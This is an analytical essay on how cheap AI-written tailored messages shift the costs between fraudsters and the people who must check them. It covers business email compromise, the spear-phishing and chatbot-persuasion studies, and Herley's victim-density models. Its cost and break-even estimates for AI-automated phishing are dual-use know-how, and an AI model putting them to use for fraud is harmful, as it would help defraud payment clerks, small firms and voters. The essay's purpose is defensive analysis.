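# Defending against personalized persuasion that costs less to send than to check

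## Why cheap tailored messages are a problem for those who receive them

Personalized persuasion uses facts about one person to get them to pay, agree or believe something. Salespeople, charities and political campaigns do it every day, mostly honestly, and swindlers have always done it too. Language models, the AI systems that write text on request, have made messages tailored to one recipient very cheap to produce. They have done less to help recipients, who still have to find out whether a message is honest and its claims are true. This scrutiny takes time and effort, and people have little of either to spare.

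The accounts clerk of a building firm receives an email in the name of the firm's electrical contractor. It mentions the site where both companies are working and asks the clerk to send the next payment to a new bank account. A person could write this email in ten minutes, and a language model can write it in seconds for next to nothing. To check it, the clerk must look up the contractor's number in the firm's own records (a fraudster would put his own number in the email), call, wait for somebody who knows about the account, and note the answer. If this takes fifteen minutes and the clerk's time costs $40 an hour, the check costs $10. The Utah Division of Risk Management recommends this call whenever a contractor's payment terms change, and the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends more generally that such changes be verified through a second channel. An honest request costs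 as much to check as a fraudulent one, because the clerk cannot tell them apart until the call is over.

Such frauds hit both small firms and large public bodies. Abtron Electric and Automation, a small Ontario company, lost $36,000 in an email scam of this type (Foran, 2026, *This Ontario small business lost $36,000 in an email scam*). In December 2024 a fraudster began sending false supplier details to Baltimore's accounts payable department, and employees changed the bank account on file for a real vendor. The scheme diverted $1.52 million, of which the city recovered $721,236 (CBS News, *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*). An official told The Baltimore Banner that no employee had broken a city policy, because the fraudster had submitted all the right documents. Apparently the procedure was to check that the documents were complete, and a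 complete set was easy to supply.

### Attention is what runs short

Herbert Simon described the general problem in a 1971 essay on designing organizations for "an information-rich world", which Conversable Economist (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and somebody has to decide where the attention goes.

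He drew an accounting point from this. Most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, so it is a mistake to count only what it costs to produce and transmit. Simon urged his friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them once they included the hours they spent reading it. (The answer alarmed them, though not enough to cancel.)

Organizations make the same mistake on a larger scale. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) highlights Simon's story of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events picked up. The ministry bought much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the minister, could read any faster.

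Nobody in that story meant any harm, but Martin Shubik, who spoke on the same panel, saw that someone could also use volume deliberately, to swindle the unwary with financial details and footnotes they do not understand. Karl Deutsch, another panellist, objected that attention is a series of operations. A person has to notice something, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry that out and learn from the result. His list is useful for estimating how much work it takes to check a message, because reading a suspicious email is usually the quickest part of dealing with it.

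### What tailoring used to cost

Bulk spam always took less effort to send than to read, so the imbalance between sender and receiver isn't new. But spam was at least generic. Tailoring messages took human labour, which limited how many tailored messages people could send.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper that Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research presented in 2010, separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from attacks that need some effort for each person. The rewards of a scalable attack grow in line with the number of targets while the costs grow more slowly, so "you attack everyone as often as possible", as Herley put it in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. An attacker who must work on each victim reaches far fewer people and has to find victims worth more than the average. Few people are, so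 most people never saw most attacks. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but finding out the dogs' names of a million users costs far more than the names are worth.

Tailoring also used to be evidence that a sender was honest, because it took work to fake. An honest contractor already knows which site the two firms share, whereas an impostor had to find out. A message with the right details was therefore more likely to be honest than one without them, and a clerk had good reason to relax on seeing them. Software that can search and write now does much of the impostor's research, at least where the facts are public. In June 2026 the planning department of Wayne County, New York, warned towns and villages about emailed demands for planning-review fees. *When Fake Invoices Reach Local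 Offices* (2026) describes how some of these emails named local officials and mentioned real proposals, with only the fees being bogus. A fraudster could have written such emails by hand for a few towns, but software makes it practical to write them for every town in the state.

Recipients can still tell an honest contractor from a stranger by private details, such as the amount of the last invoice. This check fails when the fraudster has broken into the contractor's email account, which the FBI describes as a common way to carry out these schemes.

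The evidence is mixed on whether losses have risen as writing became cheaper. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, the FBI's term for payment fraud of the kind in Baltimore. Losses came to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only 135 of those complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for about 1% of the money, but this is probably an undercount because victims can seldom tell what wrote an email. *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026), citing the banking trade body UK Finance, reports that invoice and mandate scams cost British victims £41.3 million in 2025, 4% less than the year before, and that losses on business and other non-personal accounts fell by 13%. Losses in one category in one country can fall for many reasons, including better controls, but the British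 figures are some evidence against the view that cheaper writing must lead to larger losses.

### Three comparisons

It need not mean that, and a little notation helps to show why.

- *c*, the sender's cost, is everything a sender spends per target, including research, writing, delivery and follow-up.
- *R*, the sender's return, is the revenue a dishonest sender expects from one message that nobody checks.
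- *s*, the checking cost, is what it costs the receiver to check one message, in money or in time priced at a wage.
- *L*, the loss, is what the receiver loses by acting on a dishonest message.
- *B*, the benefit, is what the receiver gains by acting on an honest one.
- π, the dishonest share, is the fraction of incoming messages of a given kind that are dishonest.

*R* and *L* are easy to mix up. *R* is an average over everyone who gets the message, including those who ignore it, while *L* is the damage to one receiver who acts. If one clerk in a hundred pays out $20,000, then *L* is $20,000 and *R* is $200.

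People who say that AI favours the sender may mean any of three things. The first is that a message costs less to send than to check (*c* < *s*), so a sender can burden a receiver cheaply. The second is that sending pays, because the sender's average return is more than the cost of sending (*R* > *c*). *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) builds on this condition, arguing that criminals who are after money have finite gains and real costs, and must come out ahead on average. The third is that checking pays, which is true if a check always finds the fraud and the average loss from acting on such messages unchecked is more than the cost of checking (π*L* > *s*). The figures below are invented, with time priced at $40 an hour.

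| Message | *c* | *R* | *s* | π | *L* | π*L* | *c* below *s*? | *R* above *c*? | π*L* above *s*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham survey | $0.05 | $0.005 | $2 | 50% | $3 | $1.50 | yes | no | no |
| Fake $50 renewal notice | $0.05 | $0.50 | $2 | 3% | $50 | $1.50 | yes | yes | no |
| Bank-details request, written with AI | $2 | $200 | $10 | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | yes | yes | yes |
| Bank-details request, researched by hand | $50 | $200 | $10 | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20 | no | yes | yes |

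Sending the sham survey costs five cents, a fortieth of what it costs to check, but the sender loses money because each one earns only half a cent. The receiver has no reason to check it, since three minutes of their time cost more than the $1.50 that checking saves on average. A profit-seeking sender would stop, though someone who enjoys wasting other people's time might continue.

The fake renewal notice is a worse problem. Its sender makes a profit of 45 cents per message, while checking each notice costs the receiver $2 and prevents an average loss of only $1.50. It therefore makes financial sense for the sender to keep sending and for the receiver not to check, so the fraud continues. Receivers acting alone will not end it. Any remedy has to make checking cheaper or come from someone better placed to act, such as the bank that handles the payments.

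The bank-details request is worth the clerk's time to check whether the fraudster uses AI or works by hand, even though the handmade version costs the sender five times what it costs to check. But cheaper tailoring raises the share of requests that receivers must check to deter fraud. If they check a fraction *q* of requests and catch every fraud they check, the sender's return falls from *R* to (1 − *q*)*R*, and sending loses money once *q* passes 1 − *c*/*R*, where *c* is the cost of a message. At $50 a message, receivers deter the fraudster by checking more than 75% of requests. At $2, they must check more than 99%. The fraudster's labour costs might once have protected a finance department that let a few requests through unchecked, but the department can no longer count on that.

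The time receivers lose to a sender's messages is an externality, a loss that falls on people other than the one who causes it. If 10,000 people each spend three minutes checking the sham survey, they lose $20,000 worth of time in total, while the sender spends $500 and takes in $50.

*B* matters when recipients try to cut that loss by discarding more mail or putting obstacles in the sender's way. A false positive is an honest message wrongly treated as dishonest. For example, a wary clerk might ignore a real contractor's new bank details, leaving the contractor unpaid. Friction is anything deliberately added to make sending a message or acting on it slower or more expensive, such as a fee for each message or a day's hold on each payment. Simon's father taught him a form of it that costs almost nothing: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Honest senders bear these fees and delays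 too, so a defence is worth having only if the losses it prevents exceed the benefits it delays or destroys.

### What the sender wants

Defences depend heavily on what a dishonest sender wants. If the sender wants money, passwords or other credentials, the scheme requires a payment or login, where a defender can add a check without judging the message. In Baltimore, a fraudster had already deceived city staff when the receiving bank flagged a payment because the company's name did not match the account holder's, The Baltimore Banner reported. Victims can sometimes recover their money, so the FBI tells them to ask their bank for a recall immediately. The loss is in dollars, which makes *L* fairly easy to estimate.

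Other senders want an institution's time or approval. They submit weak papers to a journal, inflated applications to a grant-maker or manufactured complaints to a regulator. Calling the applicant back to confirm their identity settles little, since they may well be who they claim to be and only the work is in doubt. An institution that has committed to reading everything spends *s* on every submission, including those it rejects, so the gap between *c* and *s* harms it even if no bad submission succeeds. Its advantage is that it can set conditions for submitting, such as a fee, a deposit or a limit on submissions per person. These conditions produce false positives when they lead a good author or a claimant in need to give up.

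A sender who wants to change beliefs is harder to defend against, because there is often no payment to stop and no point of entry to guard, and a change of opinion can't be recalled the way a bank can recall a payment. Every sentence in the message may be true and the selection still misleading, so checking the facts may not expose it. Part of the loss can fall on people who never saw the message, for instance through a vote. The sender may also earn no revenue, so *R* has to stand for whatever a party, a government or a company would pay for the change of mind. The remaining defenses are to find out who is speaking and who paid, to hear from the other side, and to wait. Simon remarked that people often find the hole in a fast talker's argument only the next day, though waiting helps only if they are still thinking about the argument by then.

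Some schemes combine these aims. Fraudsters who sell fake investments may spend a long time building a victim's trust before the victim sends any large sum. The FBI reports that they use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each looking different to its target. Investment fraud was the costliest category in the FBI's 2025 figures, at $8.6 billion. Payment controls act only at the end of such a scheme, when the victim may be arguing with the bank on the fraudster's behalf.

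### A general theory of costly checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), models every task as having two costs, one to automate it and one to verify the result. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work autonomously across many kinds of task.) The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so doubling computing power halves it. The cost to verify is an expert's wage multiplied by the time the truth takes to come out, divided by the expert's experience. Computing power does not appear in the second formula. Experienced experts check faster, but they are scarce and expensive, and their wages may rise faster than their speed. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the range of tasks machines can do cheaply will grow faster than the range people can afford to check,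 and that firms will be tempted to use work that nobody has checked. They also warn against having AI check AI, because two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

This paper is a general theory of the economy and does not measure persuasion. Its typical case is a firm checking the work of its own AI systems, whereas the clerk with the email is dealing with a stranger who may be lying. (The paper also uses *B* differently, for the most a firm will pay to verify a task.) Its point about how long the truth takes to come out applies best to persuasion. That takes a phone call for a changed bank account and perhaps months or years for a paper submitted to a journal. For a political belief, there may never be an answer that everyone accepts.

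The assumption that checking requires human time applies less well here. The bank that flagged Baltimore's payment only had to compare two names, which takes no expertise and no judgement of anyone's prose. Catalini and colleagues exclude such cases from verification by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when software runs a test on code, they count it as execution. This keeps the theory consistent, but a finance department cannot use it to work out how much of its own checking counts as verification.

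## Estimating what a tailored message costs its sender

Predicting whether a fraud will remain profitable, or how much harder a defence must make it, requires estimates of the sender's cost, *c*, and return, *R*. Language models have made text very cheap, and its price is usually one of the smaller items in *c*.

### Adding up the costs

Every tailored message needs research, writing and delivery, which includes getting it past spam filters. The target also has to notice the message and respond, and the sender may have to pay for the target's attention, for instance by advertising. The final step is collection, which is all the work between the first response and getting the money, such as further emails, phone calls and moving the proceeds.

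Collection costs arise only when somebody responds, so they count in proportion to the response rate. One-off costs, such as developing software, spread over all the targets. This gives

*c* = research + writing + delivery + attention + (response rate × collection cost per response) + (one-off costs ÷ number of targets)

*R* = response rate × share of responders who pay × average payment

*c* should include the sender's own time, valued at the wage the sender could earn elsewhere, so the same fraud costs less to run from a country where wages are low.

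Suppose a fraudster spends $500 on software and emails 1,000 accounts departments. The software costs 50 cents per target, and research, writing and delivery cost another 10 cents. The fraudster pays nothing for attention, because reading such emails is a clerk's job. One department in a hundred replies, and each reply takes the fraudster another hour at $20 an hour, which adds 20 cents per target for collection. The total, *c*, is 80 cents. If one in ten of the departments that reply pays $5,000, *R* is $5. If writing the emails cost nothing, the fraudster would save at most 10 cents per target. A procedure that made each reply take five hours would double *c* to $1.60, but the fraud would still be profitable.

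### A phishing experiment from 2024

Phishing uses deceptive emails to get people to click on a link or hand over credentials. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured what tailored phishing costs and how often it works in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mainly through university campuses and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

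One group received an ordinary scam email, and 12% of its members clicked on the link. An email by human experts got 54%. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own also got 54%, and AI emails that a person had reviewed and sometimes edited got 56%. In groups this small, 12% is three people and 54% is thirteen or fourteen. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the AI was slightly better or slightly worse than the experts, but both clearly did better than the ordinary scam. (Everyone in the experts' group received the same text, so the click rates say little about how much individual tailoring adds.)

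To measure how much labour the AI saved, the researchers did its work by hand for four targets. Research took them about 23 minutes per person and writing another 10, or about 34 minutes in total (figures are rounded). The AI system did both for roughly four cents in model fees.

Estimating a sender's earnings from clicks requires some assumptions. Heiding and colleagues used an industry estimate of $136 for the proceeds of a successful fraud. They found no credible figure for how many people who click on a phishing link lose money, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing, where the median is 2.35%. They valued the sender's time at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage, or at $5.47, the average Russian one.

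At the median conversion rate, an AI email earns about $1.72 per target (0.538 × $136 × 0.0235). At the American wage, it costs about 63 cents: 58 cents for one minute of labour, four cents for model use and one cent for delivery. The expert email earns about the same but costs $17.29, because it takes half an hour of an expert's time.

| Email, at US wages | Labour | Model use and delivery | *c* | *R* | Profit per target |
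|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 30 minutes per target | $17.28 | $0.01 | $17.29 | $1.73 | −$15.55 |
| Expert, 30 minutes shared by 25 targets | $0.69 | $0.01 | $0.70 | $1.73 | $1.03 |
| AI, one minute per target | $0.58 | $0.05 | $0.63 | $1.72 | $1.09 |

The row for a shared email describes the experiment better, but the published estimate does not include it. The experts wrote one invitation to join a research project, and it suited the whole group because everyone was a student or worked at a university. If the half hour counts once for the whole group, the experts' email cost 70 cents per target and was nearly as profitable as the AI's. Heiding and colleagues reply, in effect, that one email will not suit a large and varied population. That is probably right, but it means the AI's cost advantage depends on how varied the targets are and nearly disappears for 25 people with a lot in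 common.

The same problem affects the model's estimate for the ordinary scam email, which counts 15 minutes of work per target. With that much work, the scam loses money even at Russian wages and the highest conversion rate. Bulk spam is clearly profitable for some senders, so 15 minutes per copy must be too high.

The printed cost formula also mistakenly subtracts the fixed cost of each email from the cost of labour instead of adding it. The error does not affect the results table. A profit of $1.09 a minute is about $65.70 an hour, which matches the published figure, while subtracting the fixed cost would have given nearly $72.

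### How much the profit depends on the assumptions

At American wages, the AI email breaks even if 0.86% of the people who click go on to pay, while the individually written expert email needs 23%. Heiding and colleagues consider conversion rates from 0.6%, for real estate, to 7.9%, for food and drink. At 0.6%, the AI email loses about 19 cents per target. The rate for phishing could fall outside this range, since people who click on a link to a shop often want to buy something, while someone who clicks on a phishing link may notice the trick on the next page.

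Most of the AI email's cost is the one minute of human time. The paper also describes a fully automated process that needs no human time, which lowers *c* to five cents, so fewer than one in a thousand people who click have to pay. The cost therefore depends far more on whether a person spends a minute on each target than on the price of using the model.

The estimate leaves out the work of collecting the money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge, and that work could easily use up the profit. At the median conversion rate, one target in 79 pays. The fraudster makes about $86 on those 79 emails, which is two and a half hours' pay at American wages. If getting the money from the one victim and putting it somewhere safe takes longer than that, the scheme loses money. The fraudster also doesn't know in advance which of the 43 people who click will pay, and the profit covers only three and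 a half minutes of work on each of them. At Russian wages, it would cover about 23 hours per paying victim, so a patient fraudster in a low-wage country could still do well.

The table also leaves out the cost of developing the software. The paper's estimate is 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, or $16,120. A sender who pays the engineer American wages and the operator Russian wages recovers this money after 2,859 targets at the high conversion rate, 10,213 at the median and 54,123 at the low one. If both earn American wages, the median figure rises to about 14,700, and at the low rate the sender never breaks even because every email loses money.

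The researchers spent 260 hours developing their tool, at five hours a week for a year, but a sender today could probably build one in much less time because AI tools now write a lot of software. The break-even number of targets falls in proportion to the development cost, so at the median rate, a tool that took 26 hours would break even after about 1,000 targets.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, estimate that generating the text of a tailored email costs between $0.002 and $0.004. That is a tenth or less of the 2024 figure of four cents, which also covered searching the web for information about the target. The new estimate looks slightly low even for generation. At the prices the paper quotes, its own figures for the amount of text that GPT-4 read and wrote come to about 1.2 cents per email. The difference matters little, since a cent is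 far less than a minute of anyone's time is worth. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now delivery, such as getting past spam filters. For ethical reasons they did not send the emails to the people concerned, so their study does not update the share of people who click.

Even with these doubts, the estimate helps show which frauds cheap tailoring makes worthwhile. Suppose 1.27% of targets pay, which is the experts' click rate multiplied by the median conversion rate. A fraudster who spends half an hour on each target at American wages then needs to take about $1,360 from each victim to cover the cost. With AI, the figure is about $50. Both figures exclude the costs of collection and development. The payments that fraudsters divert from companies and cities are far larger than either amount, and were worth the labour before language models existed. The change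 should matter most to people who stand to lose a few hundred dollars, because tailoring a fraud to them by hand was seldom profitable.

### Persuading voters

For a sender who wants votes, the useful measure of cost is the amount spent per person persuaded. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked whether chatbots persuade people more cheaply than campaign adverts do. They ran two experiments with 10,417 participants in total.

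In the first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and by about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment used real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no consistent advantage.

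Participants in these experiments had agreed to watch or chat, whereas a campaign has to find people who will. The researchers therefore tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost about $2.39.

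Running the model accounted for only five cents of the $3.68, and almost all the rest paid for attention. A free model would have lowered the cost by little more than 1%.

Chen and colleagues calculate the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect. A chatbot conversation that costs $3.68 and has a 5-point effect comes to $74 per persuaded voter, or $48 at Prolific's price. They put the figure for adverts at $100. Chatbots are cheaper on these numbers, but the chatbot and advert estimates rest on very different assumptions.

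The researchers had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world, where people look away or think about something else. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, reasoning that campaign contact often has minimal effects and that experts tend to overrate persuasion. They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. They acknowledge this and present the exercise as a way of setting bounds. The result is a reasonable upper bound on how well chatbots might compare, but a poor best guess.

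| Method | Cost per person reached | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | Cost if 14% of each effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 (1% survives) | $7 |
| Chatbot, Meta adverts | $3.68 | $74 (100% survives) | $530 |
| Chatbot, Meta adverts and $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 (100% survives) | $380 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 (100% survives) | $340 |

With the median expert's discount applied to both methods, adverts cost about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots cost $340 to $530. Any equal discount would leave the ratio unchanged. The two methods moved people about equally, so the difference comes from the price of each contact, which is five cents for an advert view and at least $2.39 for a conversation.

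An equal discount may be unfair to chatbots, because the experts were asked about adverts that viewers cannot skip, and someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot may pay more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, adverts are cheaper than every chatbot option as long as they keep a little over 2% of theirs. The advert price is also on the high side. The figure of $50 per thousand views comes from campaign professionals' experience of the 2024 election, while Google's own range is $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, an advert would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if it kept only 1% of its effect.

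The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the study's figures as $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. These are almost identical to the earlier numbers, so the journal version probably kept the same discounts.

Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people, in which chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a campaign advert. Support was measured straight after the conversation, so how much of the advantage lasts is unknown. If all of it lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49 without a discount and between $230 and $350 with the 14% discount,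 which is still far above $7. Large effects are not limited to this topic. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more. But chatbots can't persuade people who never start the conversation.

Most people who see an advert for a chatbot don't talk to it. A Meta advert that offered $1 reached 8,253 users, and only 73 of them (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading one in twenty of them would yield 5,500 votes. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million viewers.

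Costs are much lower for a sender who does not have to buy attention. If people already consult a chatbot for political information, whoever controls it can try to persuade them for about five cents a conversation, the same as the cost of the advert view. Journals, regulators and accounts departments have to read what people send them, so their attention is also free. Anyone estimating *c* for messages to these institutions should set the cost of attention at or near zero, and should not be reassured by how hard it is to get voters to chat.

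### Finding a persuasive argument

A sender also has to decide what to say. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) tries to explain why this has taken so much skilled labour in law, politics and advertising, and why people accept other people's arguments when they could have worked out their own from public information.

In Wojtowicz's model a sender knows a number of facts, all of them true, and wants to raise a receiver's belief in some claim above a threshold. The sender chooses which facts to report. Each fact rules out some possibilities, and the receiver then updates by the ordinary rule of probability:

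P(claim, given the facts) = P(claim and facts are both true) ÷ P(facts are true)

It can be hard to tell whether any selection of facts would get the receiver over the threshold, because the effect of one fact depends on which others the receiver has heard. Suppose there are eight equally likely possibilities and the claim is true in four of them, so the receiver starts at 50%. One fact rules out two of the favourable possibilities and three of the unfavourable ones. That leaves two favourable and one unfavourable, so belief rises to 67%. A second fact rules out the other two favourable possibilities and the same three unfavourable ones, so on its own it also raises belief to 67%. Together the two facts leave a single possibility, in which the claim is false. By reporting only one of them, a sender can raise belief in a false claim without saying anything untrue.

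A sender with two facts to choose from can easily try every selection. With 20 facts there are about a million selections, and with 40 about a trillion. Wojtowicz argues that finding a persuasive selection is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but most computer scientists believe that no method can find one quickly in every case. If so, coming up with a persuasive argument is much harder than following one, as with mathematical proofs.

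Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, points out an error in Wojtowicz's original proof, which relies on the case where the sender wants the receiver to be completely certain. That case is easy because facts can only rule possibilities out, and true facts never rule out the real one. If some selection of facts eliminates every possibility in which the claim is false, reporting all the facts will too, so the sender only has to test the full set. Grastien then gives a new proof that the general problem, where the threshold may be below certainty, is hard, so Wojtowicz's conclusion stands.

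The theorem describes the worst case, and a lot of persuasion is easier. Wojtowicz notes that someone who wants to show that an average is high can report only the high numbers, without any clever search. The theorem also does not establish how good language models are at finding persuasive selections. But it suggests why a cheap machine that can search through many facts and framings might replace expensive human work, and why recipients have had less reason to do that work themselves.

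The quick check in the theorem's proof calculates how far the reported facts raise belief, assuming they are true. This makes an argument easy to adopt but doesn't verify it, so the theorem isn't good news for receivers. To verify the argument, a receiver has to find out whether the facts are true, which the model takes for granted, and whether the sender left out something that would change the answer. In the example with eight possibilities, the receiver can get from 50% to 67% with one line of arithmetic, but can't discover that the claim is false without the second fact, which the message gives no sign of.

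Suppose a homeowner gets a letter from a roofer naming three satisfied customers on the same street. The homeowner can see in a moment that the letter, taken at face value, counts in the roofer's favour. Ringing the three customers might take half an hour and would confirm that they are satisfied, but it would not reveal that nine other customers sued. To find that out, the homeowner would have to think of searching the court records.

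## Estimating who will be targeted and how much tailoring helps

Most people who receive a fraudulent message will never pay, however well the sender has tailored it. They may have no money to spare, a spouse who would talk them out of it or a bank that would block the transfer. The others are viable targets, people a given scheme would get something from, and their share of a population is its density, *d*. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley calculated how high the density must be for a fraud to be worth attempting.

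### When it pays to pursue everyone

Suppose a sender earns a profit of *V* from each viable target and loses *c* on each attempt that fails. If the sender pursues everyone, a fraction *d* of the attempts earn *V* and the rest lose *c*, so the average return per person is

*dV* − (1 − *d*)*c*

which is positive only if

*d* > *c* ÷ (*V* + *c*)

This is equivalent to *R* > *c*. *V* is what remains after costs, so a viable target brings in *V* + *c*, and the average revenue per person, *R*, is *d*(*V* + *c*).

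Let *V* be $2,000. If following up costs $20 a person, the price of an hour's work for the fraudster who emailed accounts departments, the threshold is 20 ÷ 2,020, or about one viable person in a hundred. If software does the work for 20 cents, the threshold falls to about one in ten thousand.

The population here is everyone on whom the sender spends *c*. A bulk email costs almost nothing to send, so Herley counts only the people who reply, because the fraudster has to write back to them. For such a fraud, the density to use in the formula is the one among people who would answer the message, which is usually much higher than the density among everyone with an email address.

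### Missed victims and wasted effort

When the density is below the threshold, a sender can still make money by pursuing only the people who look most promising. In Herley's model, the sender gives each person a score based on whatever is visible, such as where they live and work. Viable people tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. A low bar wastes effort on people who will never pay, and a high one misses people who would have. The average return becomes

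*d* × (share of viable people pursued) × *V* − (1 − *d*) × (share of others pursued) × *c*

The sender does best by pursuing everyone whose own chance of being viable is above *c* ÷ (*V* + *c*), which is about 1% when follow-up costs $20.

If the density of viable people falls tenfold, nearly everyone's chance of being viable also falls about tenfold. A person must then look ten times as promising as before to be worth $20, and few people do, so the sender misses a larger share of the viable people who are left.

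The figures below come from applying this model to 200 million people, with *V* at $2,000. They assume that scores in both groups follow bell curves, and that a randomly chosen viable person outscores a randomly chosen other person 90% of the time.

| Density | Viable people | Victims, follow-up at $20 | Victims, follow-up at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000,000 | 1,640,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 72,000 | 197,000 |
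| 0.01% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.001% | 2,000 | 4 | 720 |
| 0.0001% | 200 | 0.003 | 10 |

With follow-up at $20, the first tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims 23-fold, and the last cuts it more than a thousandfold. The thousandfold figure, which appears in the abstract of Herley's paper, applies to a fraud that found only four victims among 200 million people before that last fall. At densities where the fraud earns substantial money, a tenfold fall cuts the number of victims by a factor of about 20 to 70. The exact numbers depend on the bell curves. A sender who can buy a list of people who have already paid a similar fraudster starts with a high density and avoids much of this loss.

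Where 1% of people are viable, cheaper follow-up barely increases the number of victims, because a fraudster who pays $20 already finds most of them. Where one person in 100,000 is viable, cheaper follow-up raises the number of victims from 4 to about 720. People who would fall only for an unusual scheme used to be fairly safe, because nobody could afford to look for them.

It also takes up a lot of other people's time. At a density of 0.01%, the fraudster who pays $20 pursues about 57,000 people who will never send any money, while the one who pays 20 cents pursues about 36 million such people.

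### Judging whether a group is worth targeting

To be viable, a target has to believe the story, act on it and send the money in a way that nobody can reverse. Herley points out that everybody knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is not a sure way to make money. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025) describes Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician in California, who gave his card details to a fraudster claiming he owed delivery fees. His bank blocked the $200 charge, so by Herley's definition Gan was not a viable target for that scheme, even though he fell for it.

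A group can estimate its density by multiplying the shares of people who would get past each step. Suppose a fraudster sends volunteer treasurers of sports clubs a fake supplier's invoice that would earn $2,000 if paid. Of the treasurers who reply, 10% can make a payment alone, 10% of those would pay without calling the supplier, and the bank would let half of those payments through. The density is then 0.5%. A fraudster who spends $20 on each reply loses about $10 per reply, and one who spends 20 cents gains about $10.

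If the clubs then bring in a second signature, so that only 1% of treasurers can pay alone, the density falls to 0.05%. Against the $20 fraudster the clubs were already below the threshold. The 20-cent fraudster still makes about 80 cents per treasurer, and the clubs would need to cut the density by another factor of five to stop him. (These figures are invented, but a real club could replace them by asking its treasurers what they would do.)

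The relevant density of viable targets is the density within whichever group the fraudster can recognize. If club websites list treasurers' names and duties, that group is treasurers, and a much lower density among the general public doesn't protect them.

Groups also benefit when their members have different weaknesses. In one of Herley's examples, a sender does best by pursuing 34% of viable people. If those people's weaknesses instead fall into 20 types, each needing its own scheme, the sender can profitably pursue only about 2% of the people. Clubs that all follow the same payment procedure are therefore easier to exploit than clubs whose procedures vary, even if no procedure is better than the others. This protection also weakens as follow-up gets cheaper.

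### Why scammers told implausible stories

Herley used the model to explain why scammers who promise a share of a hidden fortune often say they are in Nigeria, even though the country is widely associated with this kind of fraud. On one website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named a different West African country.

Scam emails cost almost nothing to send, but each reply begins a long correspondence. A more believable story would bring in more replies, including some from people who would pay. It would also attract many people who would recognize the scam after a week of emails, and the scammer would have wasted that time. An absurd story puts these people off at the start, so the few who answer are unusually likely to pay.

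Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley knew which emails scammers sent but had no data on which ones worked. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian stories and earn almost nothing from them, while a small number of better stories bring in the money. There are also more ordinary explanations for the Nigerian story. The first scammers were presumably Nigerian, and their friends and relatives may have copied them. Some victims also travel to check that the deal is real, and it is easier for scammers to stage a meeting with a fake minister in their own country.

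The density threshold still holds despite this objection because it is arithmetic. The claim that scammers benefit from telling bad stories is plausible but still a conjecture.

If this explanation is right, absurd stories should become rarer as conversation gets cheaper. A fraudster who pays 20 cents to pursue each reply can afford to pursue many people who drop out, so a believable story is worth more to him than before. Recipients who have learned to recognize fraud by its clumsiness would then miss more of it.

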